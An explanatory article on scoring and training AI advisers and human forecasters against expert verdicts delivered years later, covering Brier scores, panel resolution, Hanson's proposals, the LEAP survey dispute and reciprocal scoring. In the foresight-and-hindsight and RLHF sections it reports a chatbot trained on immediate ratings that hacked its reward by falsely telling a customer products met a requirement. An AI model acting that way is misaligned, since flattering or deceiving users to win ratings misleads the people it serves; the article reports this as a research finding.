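# Training and evaluating AI on judgments delivered long after the decision

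## What a late verdict is and why anyone would wait for one

A late verdict is a judgment on a decision given long after it was made, usually with knowledge of what followed. Public inquiries and audits often deliver such verdicts. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers can use a judgment from 2031 to score forecasts that people or AI systems made in 2026, or to train a system to make decisions that experts still endorse years later. The approach is of interest mainly where nobody can measure the quality of a decision when it is made, because the consequences take years to appear or experts need years to agree about them.

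Research funding is an example. Suppose that in 2026 a funder has money for only one of two projects, developing a new battery material or finding a cheaper way to recycle existing batteries. An AI adviser reads both proposals and recommends the battery material, giving a 70% probability that experts will later consider it the better choice. The funder follows the advice, and in 2031 a panel of experts judges which project was the better choice.

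The decision is the adviser's 2026 recommendation, based on what the adviser could know at the time. The consequences are what happens over the next five years, such as published papers, failed experiments, or a competitor succeeding first. The verdict is the panel's 2031 judgment of those consequences, which a different panel might read differently. Someone then has to use the verdict, either to score the adviser's forecast or to adjust the adviser's software so that similar recommendations become more or less likely. Any of these can go wrong even when the others don't. A sound decision can turn out badly through bad luck, and a fair verdict can lead to a bad adjustment if the training software credits the wrong earlier action.

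The panel can inspect what the battery project produced, but however long it waits, it can only imagine what the recycling project would have produced, because the funder paid for only one of them.

### Why wait until 2031

Funders are already trying out AI for the 2026 part of this example. In September 2026, the public funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) announced a trial of AI on past applications, which will compare the AI's conclusions with the decisions people made at the time. In a UKRI-funded cybersecurity call, an AI tool rejected half of the applications before any person had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash, CRANE, the body behind the call, promised to look at all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage'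 to be reassessed* (2026). By contrast, the European Research Council's guidelines, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), forbid reviewers to use AI for any assessment of a proposal's merit.

The obvious test of such a tool is whether it agrees with human reviewers. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) ran that test on 2,267 British applications. The best of six openly available models produced a ranking that correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores, where 1 would be an identical order and 0 no relation. Larger and newer models may well do better, but even perfect agreement would only reproduce the judgment of 2026, and there is reason to doubt how well that judgment works as a forecast.

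Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, examined 102,740 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all with review scores in the best fifth. They tested how well the scores separated grants whose papers later collected many citations from grants whose papers collected few. In a random pair with one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant has the better review score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 334 produced no citations. Scores like these would give a funder very little help in choosing between two good proposals.

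However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the reviewers. Lindner and Nakamura, both at the NIH's own review centre, pointed out in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (2015) that results exist only for funded projects, so the calculation leaves out the proposals that reviewers scored worst. NIH institutes also negotiate changes with applicants after the review, so the project that runs is not quite the one the reviewers scored.

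Conference papers avoid the problem of missing results, since authors can publish a rejected paper elsewhere. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) followed 10,625 papers that a computer-science conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024. Those with the highest average review scores later collected more citations than papers drawn by lottery from the same pool would have. Wang could verify later citations for only about 70% of the papers, and reviewers of a finished paper have more evidence than reviewers of a plan. Even so, early judgment seems to carry some information. It is least informative among close contenders, where a funder most needs help, and by 2031 the panel will have evidence that no reader of the proposals had.

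### Foresight and hindsight evaluation

Foresight evaluation means judging an action before its consequences happen. A reviewer who reads the adviser's recommendation in 2026 and finds it convincing is giving a foresight evaluation. Hindsight evaluation means judging an action after observing its consequences, as the panel does in 2031.

An immediate verdict and a late one can differ for a reason that has little to do with the evaluator's competence. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training chatbots, defines foresight value as the benefit a person expects, given what they believe after talking to the AI system. The system helped form those beliefs, so it can raise its foresight value by making the person too optimistic. Hindsight value is the benefit to expect under a model of the world that the conversation cannot alter. In one of the paper's experiments, people shopped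 with the help of a chatbot trained using immediate ratings. They rated the service 3.74 out of 5 on average right after deciding what to buy, but the average fell to 2.65 once the buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements.

An AI adviser that learned from reviewers' reactions in 2026 would be under the same pressure, because a persuasive case for the battery project would be rewarded as much as a correct one. But hindsight can also distort judgment, because the panel sees an outcome that depended partly on luck. Even if the adviser's 70% was exactly right, the panel will prefer the other project three times in ten, and treating each of those cases as an error would penalise sound decisions.

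### Questions settled by a fact and questions settled by a judgment

In forecasting, resolution means settling a question so that the forecasts can be scored. Some questions resolve on a fact anyone can look up, such as whether the battery project published a paper by the end of 2030. Whether the project was worthwhile, or was the better choice, is a matter of judgment. One way to settle such a question is expert-consensus resolution, in which the answer is whatever a named group of experts says at a later date.

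Real funders ask questions of both types. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has its staff write down forecasts when they recommend a grant. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) gives examples. One staff member estimated a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. Another estimated a 75% chance that a trusted expert would consider a grantee's work "very good" after two years.

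Facts are easier to establish than judgments and harder to dispute, but they are often a poor substitute for what the funder wanted to know. A worthless project can still lead to a publication. Citation counts have a similar weakness. *ReviewGuard* (2026) compares an AI reviewer's ratings with the later citations of papers that human reviewers had first turned down, and cautions that a match does not establish that the rejection was a mistake, since the authors may have improved the paper after it was rejected. Judgments come closer to what the funder wanted to know, but they depend on who makes them. At Open Philanthropy, the person who made a prediction typically also scored it, which Prieto lists among the possible sources of bias.

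Vague wording can ruin a question of either type. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found that they were often too imprecise for anyone to judge their accuracy.

### Scoring a forecast of 0.7

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The most common one for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. For a single question it is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Lower scores are better. The adviser gave a probability of 0.7 that the panel would choose the battery project. The score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the panel chooses that project and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it chooses the recycling project.

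The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains, that forecasters who want the best score have an incentive to report the probability they believe. Let q be the true chance of a yes and p the reported probability. The expected score is then q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, relies on this result for its scoring. With a true chance of 0.7, the figures are as follows.

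| Reported probability | Score if yes | Score if no | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Exaggerating to 0.9 worsens the adviser's average score exactly as much as retreating to 0.5. But when a panel's judgment settles the question, q is the chance that the panel will say yes. The rule then gives the adviser a reason to predict the panel's judgment honestly. That prediction is an honest view of the two projects only to the extent that the panel judges well.

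Evaluators average over many questions because a single score of 0.49 could come from a bad adviser or an unlucky one. Open Philanthropy's mean was 0.217 over 743 predictions, compared with 0.25 for someone who answers 50% every time. (Some researchers use a version of the score that is twice as large, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable.) The results needed for such averages arrive slowly. By March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions, but about half had not yet come due, and only 13% were about outcomes four or more years away. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2024) made 660 grant forecasts between 2021 and 2023 and had results for 198 of them when it first reviewed the whole set.

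### From a score to a trained system

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent by trial and reward. The agent observes its situation and picks an action using its policy, a rule that is usually a neural network. It then receives a reward, which is a number. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor for each step of delay. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a factor of 0.99 reduces a reward of 1.0 to 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to arrive. A scoring rule can supply the reward. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) had a language model produce eight forecasts for each question about a news event. They scored each forecast against what happened and adjusted the model to make forecasts with above-average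 scores more likely. A separate resolver that never saw the forecasts determined the outcomes. The funder could in principle train its adviser the same way in 2031, with the panel's verdict in place of the news.

Often no formula captures what people want, and developers then turn to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect data on which outputs people prefer and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards outputs that the reward model rates highly. People usually state a preference as soon as they have read the outputs, so for advice with later consequences the reward model learns to imitate a foresight evaluation.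 This allows reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the training signal in a way its designers did not want. For example, the shopping chatbot that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two products met a screen resolution requirement when neither did.

### Three methods that share a word

Three kinds of method use later knowledge in scoring or training. The first, forecasts settled by later experts, scores a probability given at the time of the decision against the experts' eventual answer. The second, hindsight relabelling, takes the record of a past attempt, often a failed one, and treats whatever the attempt achieved as the goal, which turns the record into a training example of success. In the third, feedback after delayed outcomes, an evaluator gives a rating or preference based on an AI system's output and its consequences, and the system can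 learn from that feedback. The consequences may be real, or a model may invent plausible ones, which is called hindsight simulation.

All three are called "hindsight", but they serve different purposes, and good results with one are not evidence for another. Suppose the battery project never produces its material but discovers a useful solvent. The 2031 panel would have to decide whether the solvent justified the money, and its answer would settle the adviser's forecast. An evaluator who learned about the solvent could rate the 2026 recommendation in light of it. A relabelling algorithm would store the project as a successful search for a solvent. That record could help a system learn how to find solvents, but it would not show whether the funder should have paid for one.

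## Forecasts settled by a later panel of experts

To score the adviser's 70% forecast in the battery example, the funder has to set the question, the judges and the counting rule in 2026, before anyone knows how the project will turn out. Otherwise, when the funder consults the experts in 2031, a disappointed party can argue that it asked the wrong people or counted their answers the wrong way.

### From the question to the score

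A question for the panel works better if it names the alternatives, the date and the basis of comparison. An example is "In June 2031, will the panel say that the battery project did more to lower the cost of batteries than the recycling project would have?" If the question is only "Was the battery project worthwhile?", each judge has to apply their own standard.

Next the funder names the judges or sets a rule for choosing them. A list of names is simple, but people retire, die or join one of the companies concerned. A rule will still work in 2031. For example, the funder might draw ten researchers at random from those who have recently published on batteries and have no tie to either applicant. With a rule, though, the forecaster must also predict who will be working in the field in 2031 and what they will value.

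The adviser records a probability, and the funder stores it where nobody can revise it. After the wait, the funder polls the judges, preferably one by one and without telling them the forecast, so that it can't influence their verdict.

If six of the ten judges choose the battery project and four choose the recycling project, the adviser's score depends on how their votes are counted.

| Counting rule | What the adviser's 0.7 means | Outcome | Squared error |
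|---|---|---|---|
| Majority decides | Chance that most judges choose the battery project | 1 | 0.09 |
| Share of votes | Expected share of judges who choose the battery project | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Void unless two-thirds agree | Chance that the battery project wins, if two-thirds agree | None | No score |

With an odd number of judges, a majority rule always gives an answer, but it treats a narrow split the same as a unanimous vote. The share rule preserves the split, but the adviser must then forecast something other than a probability. The void rule doesn't force a verdict from a divided panel, but its forecasts are easy to misread. Suppose the adviser thinks there is a 42% chance that at least two-thirds of the judges will favour the battery project, an 18% chance that at least two-thirds will favour recycling, and a 40% chance of neither. The honest forecast under the void rule is 0.42 /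 (0.42 + 0.18), or 70%. A funder might take this to mean that experts will probably endorse the battery project, when the adviser thinks a clear endorsement is less likely than not.

Voided questions also drop out of the adviser's record, so the average score covers only the decisions on which experts came to agree. An adviser could perform very poorly on the contested decisions without anyone noticing.

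### Hanson's historians

For decades, the economist Robin Hanson has proposed designs of this kind for academic research. His forecasters are traders in a prediction market. They buy and sell contracts that pay according to how a question resolves, so the current price serves as a forecast.

In *Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets* (2014), Hanson suggests betting on abstract scientific claims and settling the bets by what academics believe a century or two later, provided they have reached a strong consensus by then. A research patron would subsidise a market maker, a trader who is always ready to buy and sell, so that people with good information could profit by trading on it. Hanson is optimistic because academics now agree on many claims that their predecessors hotly debated. Where no consensus forms, Hanson takes this as a sign that research on the question was worth less, so the patron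 loses little when the bets lapse. That is plausible for a patron who can choose among topics, but it is less useful to the battery funder, who has to pick a project whether or not experts will ever agree about it.

Hanson thinks a good judge would know the field and enough history to understand what a claim meant when it was first written. He expects some politics and corruption over who qualifies as a judge. One reader of the post objected that such bets would encourage researchers to hide data and publish false results.

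In *How To Fund Prestige Science*, Hanson proposes hiring historians of science to judge which papers deserved attention, something a consensus on a claim doesn't show. Every paper would have a small chance of being selected after about 30 years. The historians would study each selected paper and rank it against others of its time. They would consider whether its claims were true and new, how much the topic mattered and how strong the arguments were. They would also consider how much influence the paper had and how much it could have had if more people had read it.

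Several groups of historians would work without knowing of one another, and the median of their ranks would become the official rank. If three groups rank a paper 10th, 12th and 90th, the median is 12 while the mean is about 37, so one eccentric or corrupt group has little effect. Traders could sell their contracts before the 30 years were up, as holders of 30-year bonds do.

There would be perhaps a one-in-three chance that a new generation would re-evaluate the historians' work after another 30 years. Historians whose rankings held up would gain money and status. This gives the historians a reason to be careful, but also a reason to guess what the next generation will think, which may differ from what the evidence supports.

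### Paying for a verdict a century away

Hanson's *Shoulda-Listened Futures* proposes a way to fund thorough historical research, which is expensive. Authors who believe the world unfairly ignored them each pay a small fee, a fund invests it, and historians receive the proceeds a century or two later. To limit the expense, the historians evaluate only a random 1% of the works. Meanwhile, a market forecasts what they would say about each one.

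At a real return of 3% a year, $1 grows to 1.03¹⁰⁰, or about $19.20, in a century. If each work carries a $10 fee and historians judge one work in a hundred, the fees from all hundred works pay for that one judgment. The budget for each judged work is therefore 10 × 19.2 × 100, or about $19,200.

| Real return | Wait | $1 grows to | Budget per judged work, with a $10 fee and 1% judged |
|---|---|---|---|
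| 3% | 5 years | $1.16 | $1,160 |
| 3% | 30 years | $2.43 | $2,430 |
| 3% | 100 years | $19.20 | $19,200 |
| 6% | 100 years | $339 | $339,000 |
| 3% | 200 years | $369 | $369,000 |

Interest adds only 16% over five years, so a research funder who wanted affordable verdicts by 2031 would save money almost entirely by judging fewer decisions. Interest adds much more over a century, but the fund has to last that long. In a later post, *Intellectual Prestige Futures*, Hanson calculates that $1 would become $1 million in 204 years if "the taxman stays aside" and the money earns 7% a year, the average return after inflation on large US companies' shares between 1871 and 2021. Because returns are uncertain, Hanson also suggests fixing the amount spent on each evaluation and letting the share of works that historians examine rise or fall with the fund.

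Historians whose salaries came from neglected authors might be tempted to rate them all highly. Hanson would therefore have the historians redistribute a fixed total of attention, based on measures such as publications and citations at the time, so that they could give one work more only by giving another less. They would judge whether a different distribution would have helped the world recognise valuable truths sooner. Hanson would let them apply the values of their own time, which makes their task easier but means that today's authors are betting on values they can't know.

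These proposals all assume that competent historians would independently reach similar verdicts. Hanson recommends checking this by hiring several teams now to rank work from past centuries, comparing their results, and perhaps repeating the test a decade or two later. This would be cheap compared with the scheme itself. If two teams disagree today about which papers of the 1850s deserved more readers, traders betting on the verdicts of 2125 would mostly be predicting which team will be chosen. Hanson reports no results from such a test in any of these posts.

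### A council for AI questions

People who forecast AI progress have needed judges over much shorter periods. The AI Forecasting Resolution Council was a group of AI researchers who volunteered to settle questions that no public record could answer. A project called Parallel Forecast managed the council and offered its services to any forecasting platform.

In one of the founders' examples, someone predicts in 2000 that by 2020 a program could reach superhuman strength at the board game Othello purely by playing against itself. The techniques existed by 2020, but if nobody had built the program, the prediction would count as wrong if judged only on what happened. The council could instead rule on whether someone could have built it with 2020 technology. It could also settle definitions, compare results from different tests, or judge how plausible a line of research looked three years later.

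Anyone who wanted a ruling filled in a form, and the council promised to say within a week whether it would take the case and when it could decide. The founders launched it as a trial, planned to recruit more members and set up a public database of verdicts. The council seems to have stopped operating without publishing a body of rulings or announcing its closure. If so, it offers no evidence about how consistent such rulings would be, but it does illustrate a practical risk, since anyone who had named the council as the judge of a question for 2030 would now need a substitute.

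### Twenty-three per cent of what?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, uses the forecasters themselves as judges. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy specialists. Sixty "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and about 1,400 members of the public also take part. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys and offers prizes for accuracy.

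Facts will settle most of the panel's questions. One question is what the best AI score will be on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and the answer will come from figures published by Epoch AI, the organisation behind the test. If no credible figures exist, the institute will consult at least three experts from outside the panel. For a few questions, the answer is the panel's own later opinion. One of these is what percentage of the expert panelists will agree in 2030 that shallow reasoning is a serious limitation of the best AI systems.

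The first survey applied this approach to AI progress in general. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that rarely solves hard problems in a new way. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. Respondents estimated what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

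The institute published the results in November 2025, reporting that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world closest to the rapid scenario. Within days, Bouchard (2025) criticised the question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, and soon afterwards objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Bouchard pointed out that forecasting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is not the same as giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

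A second critic, who writes as titotal, set out the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). Three quantities are easy to confuse here. The survey question was about the percentage of panelists who will choose "rapid", a footnote described the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer, and the main text reported the chance that progress will be rapid.

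An example with numbers shows how far apart the answers can be. Take a panelist who thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the panelist expects 90% of the panel to say so. If it doesn't, the panelist still expects 20% to choose "rapid", because some people will read the scenarios differently or be impressed by less. The expected share is

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361.

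So a panelist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should expect, on average, that about 36% of the panel will choose it. Whether 36% is the best answer depends on the scoring rule. If the answer is s, the expected squared error is 0.23(s − 0.90)² + 0.77(s − 0.20)², which equals (s − 0.361)² + 0.087 and is smallest when s is 36.1%. Under absolute error, the distance between the answer and the result, the best answer is the median of the possible results. The median is 20%, because the panelist puts 77% of the probability on that share.

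| Answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.113 | 0.161 |
| 23% | 0.104 | 0.177 |
| 36% | 0.087 | 0.247 |

The panelist's belief, 23%, is not the best answer under either rule. More seriously, nobody can work back from the published 23% to what the experts believed, because the survey did not include questions about how they expected the panel to choose. If a panelist who holds these views about the panel answers 23%, the implied chance of rapid progress is (0.23 − 0.20) / 0.70, or about 4%. If the panelist instead expects 50% of the panel to choose "rapid" when it is true and 10% when it is not, the same answer implies a chance of about 33%.

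Bouchard also gave the simpler example of asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. The result will be close to either 0% or 100%, so Bouchard reasoned that someone who thinks an eruption 51% likely should answer 100%. That is correct if answers are scored by absolute error. According to titotal, however, the institute used squared error, under which the best answer when the panel will be unanimous is the forecaster's own probability, 51%. But few people would work this out partway through a survey, particularly when the question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages. One of the superforecasters admitted misreading the question.

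### The defence and the correction

One of the report's authors replied beneath Bouchard's post that the institute had deliberately made the resolution depend on the panel so that it could reward accuracy. The panelists who say in 2030 that progress was rapid can be counted, even if people still disagree about whether it was. Ezra Karger, another author, told titotal that the design also separates a person's own fixed opinion from their view of their peers. A panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give a useful estimate of what the others will say. Karger added that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that the criticism had no large effect on them.

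The argument about rewards is good and applies to every question that needs a judge. The argument about stubborn panelists is weaker. As titotal replied, a 50% forecast could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is an even bet and that the panel will recognise it, or from someone who thinks the panelists will choose at random, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. Karger is right that most of the report stands, but the scenario question was one of the few about AI progress as a whole, and readers were likely to quote it.

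By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the wording. The report now describes the average expert as predicting that 23% of panelists will say the rapid scenario fits best. This is accurate, but few readers would think to ask what share of a panel will choose a scenario.

Bouchard had earlier complained that even the slow scenario included household robots that load dishwashers, which left no lower option for a respondent who expected less. The report's author answered that "best matching" covers any outcome below the slow scenario, and mentioned that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. If people disagree about which scenario describes the present, panelists in the 2030 poll may also disagree about which one came true.

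titotal proposed asking separately for the chance of rapid progress, the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer, and the share of panelists who will choose it if progress really is rapid. The institute couldn't score the first answer, but it would show what the experts believe. The others would keep an incentive for accuracy.

The institute has since used a simpler form for at least one question. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey in which the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The answer to the question will be yes or no, so a probability is the natural response.

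In the earlier example, a majority rule would have removed the distortion. 90% of the panel choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and 20% do when it isn't, so the majority is right in both cases and the panelist's honest answer is 23%, which matches their belief. This works only if the majority is certain to be right. If the majority instead has a 90% chance of saying "rapid" when progress is rapid and a 20% chance when it isn't, the honest answer is 36% again.

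### When facts can settle a 25-year forecast

Some forecasts can be scored without judges, even decades later. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 against the state of the world in 2022. The forecasters had estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that particular borders would change or regions secede.

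The researchers had chosen subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change. On the nuclear questions, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the other forecasters. Both scores are much better than Open Philanthropy's 0.217, but mainly because the events were rare, and forecasters can score well by predicting that rare events won't happen. The specialists' warnings were also more reliable, since they were wrong 23% of the time when they put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, expertise gave no detectable advantage, with scores of 0.097 for specialists and 0.092 for the rest.

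The exercise is thin evidence about long-range skill. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent roughly a minute on each country. They answered in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of the answers were zero. The exercise is more persuasive as a demonstration that facts can settle old forecasts, because nobody had to keep a panel together for 25 years or ask the forecasters' successors for their opinions.

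Even so, the facts needed some interpretation. Tetlock and colleagues had to decide whether India became a declared nuclear power only with its 1998 tests or already counted as one some years earlier, and whether the border between China and India had changed. In such disputes, they calculated the scores both ways. Counting the border as changed worsened the 25-year border scores from 0.15 to 0.17, about equally for specialists and others. Treating India as a declared power earlier did not change the five-year nuclear scores. A funder could similarly poll two separate panels of experts and check whether the adviser's score depends on which panel's verdicts it uses.

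Relying on facts also limits the questions one can ask. Israel has never officially admitted having nuclear weapons, so under the 1988 wording it counts as a country where nothing changed. A forecaster interested in how many countries could fight a nuclear war would want a different answer.

Forecasts settled by facts can also take a long time to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute ran another project, a tournament on threats to human survival, and had outcomes for 38 of its 172 questions when it published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Researchers have looked for ways to score forecasters before the outcomes are known. One is reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes as challenging top forecasters to predict one another's judgments.

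## Scoring a judgment before the verdict arrives

A score that arrives in 2031 can't help the funder decide in 2027 whether to trust the adviser. The funder can instead use a proxy signal, an early measurement or prediction that stands in for the missing verdict. It could come from other forecasters, a careful judge who examines a random sample of cases, a model that predicts what a careful judge would conclude, or the early results of the projects.

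### Predicting the other panel

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed recruiting forecasters with strong records, dividing them into independent teams, and scoring each person on how closely they predict the median of the other team's forecasts. Suppose the other team's median for the battery project is 0.62. A forecaster who answered 0.70 has a squared error of (0.70 − 0.62)² = 0.0064, one who answered 0.50 has an error of 0.0144, and the organiser can pay both the same day.

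The method also covers the recycling project, which the funder turned down. No panel will ever observe what it would have produced, but two teams can still predict each other's forecasts of the outcome.

Scoring forecasters against their peers' forecasts also reduces the effect of luck. As *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* points out, the uncertainty of events adds error to any measure of skill that relies on outcomes. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7, and two forecasters answer 0.7 and 0.5. If the event doesn't happen, the better forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.49 and the worse one gets 0.25, where lower is better, so the worse forecaster wins three times in ten. If both are scored against a median close to 0.7, the better forecaster wins every time. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, from a professional forecaster's newsletter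 called Telling the Future, it takes about 100 questions to tell skill from luck using outcomes, and scores based on peers' forecasts rate people almost as well.

### Why forecasters should meet at the truth

People who are paid to match one another could in principle settle on any answer. Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if their answers all match. The lazy answer is 0, a quick web search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling suggests 500 million. Each of these figures is an equilibrium, because if all three forecasters give it, none of them can gain by changing their answer alone.

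Now suppose that Anna always does the serious modelling, and that Bob and Charlie know someone in the group does. The easier answers can no longer win, so Bob and Charlie have to do the modelling too. This works only if the prize is large enough to justify the effort and everyone expects careful forecasters to arrive at the same answer, though that answer need not be correct.

The paper also has a more general model. Each forecaster spends effort to get a reading x of the true quantity θ, and more effort makes the reading less noisy. The forecaster cares about being right, with weight a, and about the prize for matching the others' average forecast m, with weight b. The best forecast f minimises the expected value of a(f − θ)² + b(f − m)², which gives

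f = (a·E[θ | x] + b·E[m | x]) / (a + b).

If the readings are unbiased, the forecaster's best guess of θ is x. The other forecasters' readings also centre on θ, so x is also the best guess of their average, and the forecaster reports x. A larger prize leads forecasters to put in more effort, which improves their readings.

This depends on the readings being unbiased. If everyone relied on the same misleading study, every reading is too high by the same amount. Each forecast and the average then rise together, so the gap between them stays the same and nobody loses any of the prize for the shared error.

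A forecaster also has a reason to leave out information that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Finding the fact helps only if the person who finds it convinces enough teammates to move the team's median. To prevent collusion between friends on different teams, the paper recommends anonymous membership and more than two teams.

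The quality of the group matters even more. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, strong forecasters in a tournament full of weak ones would correctly predict the others' poor answer, and everyone would converge on it.

### A randomised comparison with Brier scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked people on an online survey platform to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including the price of oil, new COVID-19 cases in India and the temperature in Sydney. The analysis covered 1,284 people, randomly divided into three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes on accuracy, measured against what happened. Another competed for the same prizes on how close their forecasts were to those of 17 superforecasters. The control group learned that a lottery would decide who won.

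The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations, with the control group's mean set to zero. Lower is better.

| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error across the whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The first two groups did not differ significantly on the central forecasts, the study's main measure. When each person's low and high estimates were also included, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse, and the difference was probably not chance (p = 0.03). Both groups beat the control group and spent similar amounts of time on the survey.

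This experiment is good evidence that people will work as hard to predict good forecasters as to predict events. It is weaker evidence about the full method, in which two teams predict each other, because the superforecasters were competing on real outcomes, so the target was tied to reality. The questions also resolved within a month, and the current oil price is already a useful guide over such a short period. For a question about 2031, the people who supply the target may have no track record on similar questions.

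### Thirteen COVID-19 policies

Karger and colleagues tested the two-team version in August 2020, when two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters spent two weeks on US policy. They forecast how many people would die of COVID-19 in 2020, and then how many would die if the whole country immediately adopted a particular policy. The 13 options were 11 single policies and two bundles. The word "immediately" was important because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecast of deaths "if there is a mask mandate" could be higher than a forecast without one, even if masks save lives.

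The two teams had no contact but ranked the policies by lives saved in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Their combined forecasts put a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order first, with more than 40,000 lives saved in 2020, and a $20 billion vaccine prize last. Later studies found that banning large gatherings had little effect, as the teams had expected, but several found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had rated the best single policy. Astral Codex Ten called the order reasonable but said that even a perfect match with the best published study wouldn't have been very impressive, since both teams could have found and copied that study.

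The forecasts that assumed no change in policy did resolve. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 the forecast was about 110,000, and the country had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September. If the other team's median for 2020 was 280,000, a forecaster who correctly predicted 379,000 would have missed that target by 99,000 and earned less than one who predicted 280,000. The ranking of policies might still be right despite such an error, because it depends on differences between forecasts. The estimated number of lives saved is less likely to be right, since a policy that prevents a fixed share of deaths saves more people in a worse pandemic.

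Of the 19 participants who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, concedes that agreement between teams can reflect shared misconceptions. It proposes pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one and checking how quickly the two kinds of forecast diverge as the horizon lengthens. The researchers expected the reciprocal forecasts to hold up better but had no data on this.

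### What the 2022 tournament has shown so far

The tournament on threats to human survival mentioned above, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute released the first accuracy results in September 2025. On the questions that had resolved, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and they tended to be wrong in the same direction. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the progress AI made on four tests, and specialists had given it 24.6%. One of the four was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems achieved a gold-medal performance in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Both groups also expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

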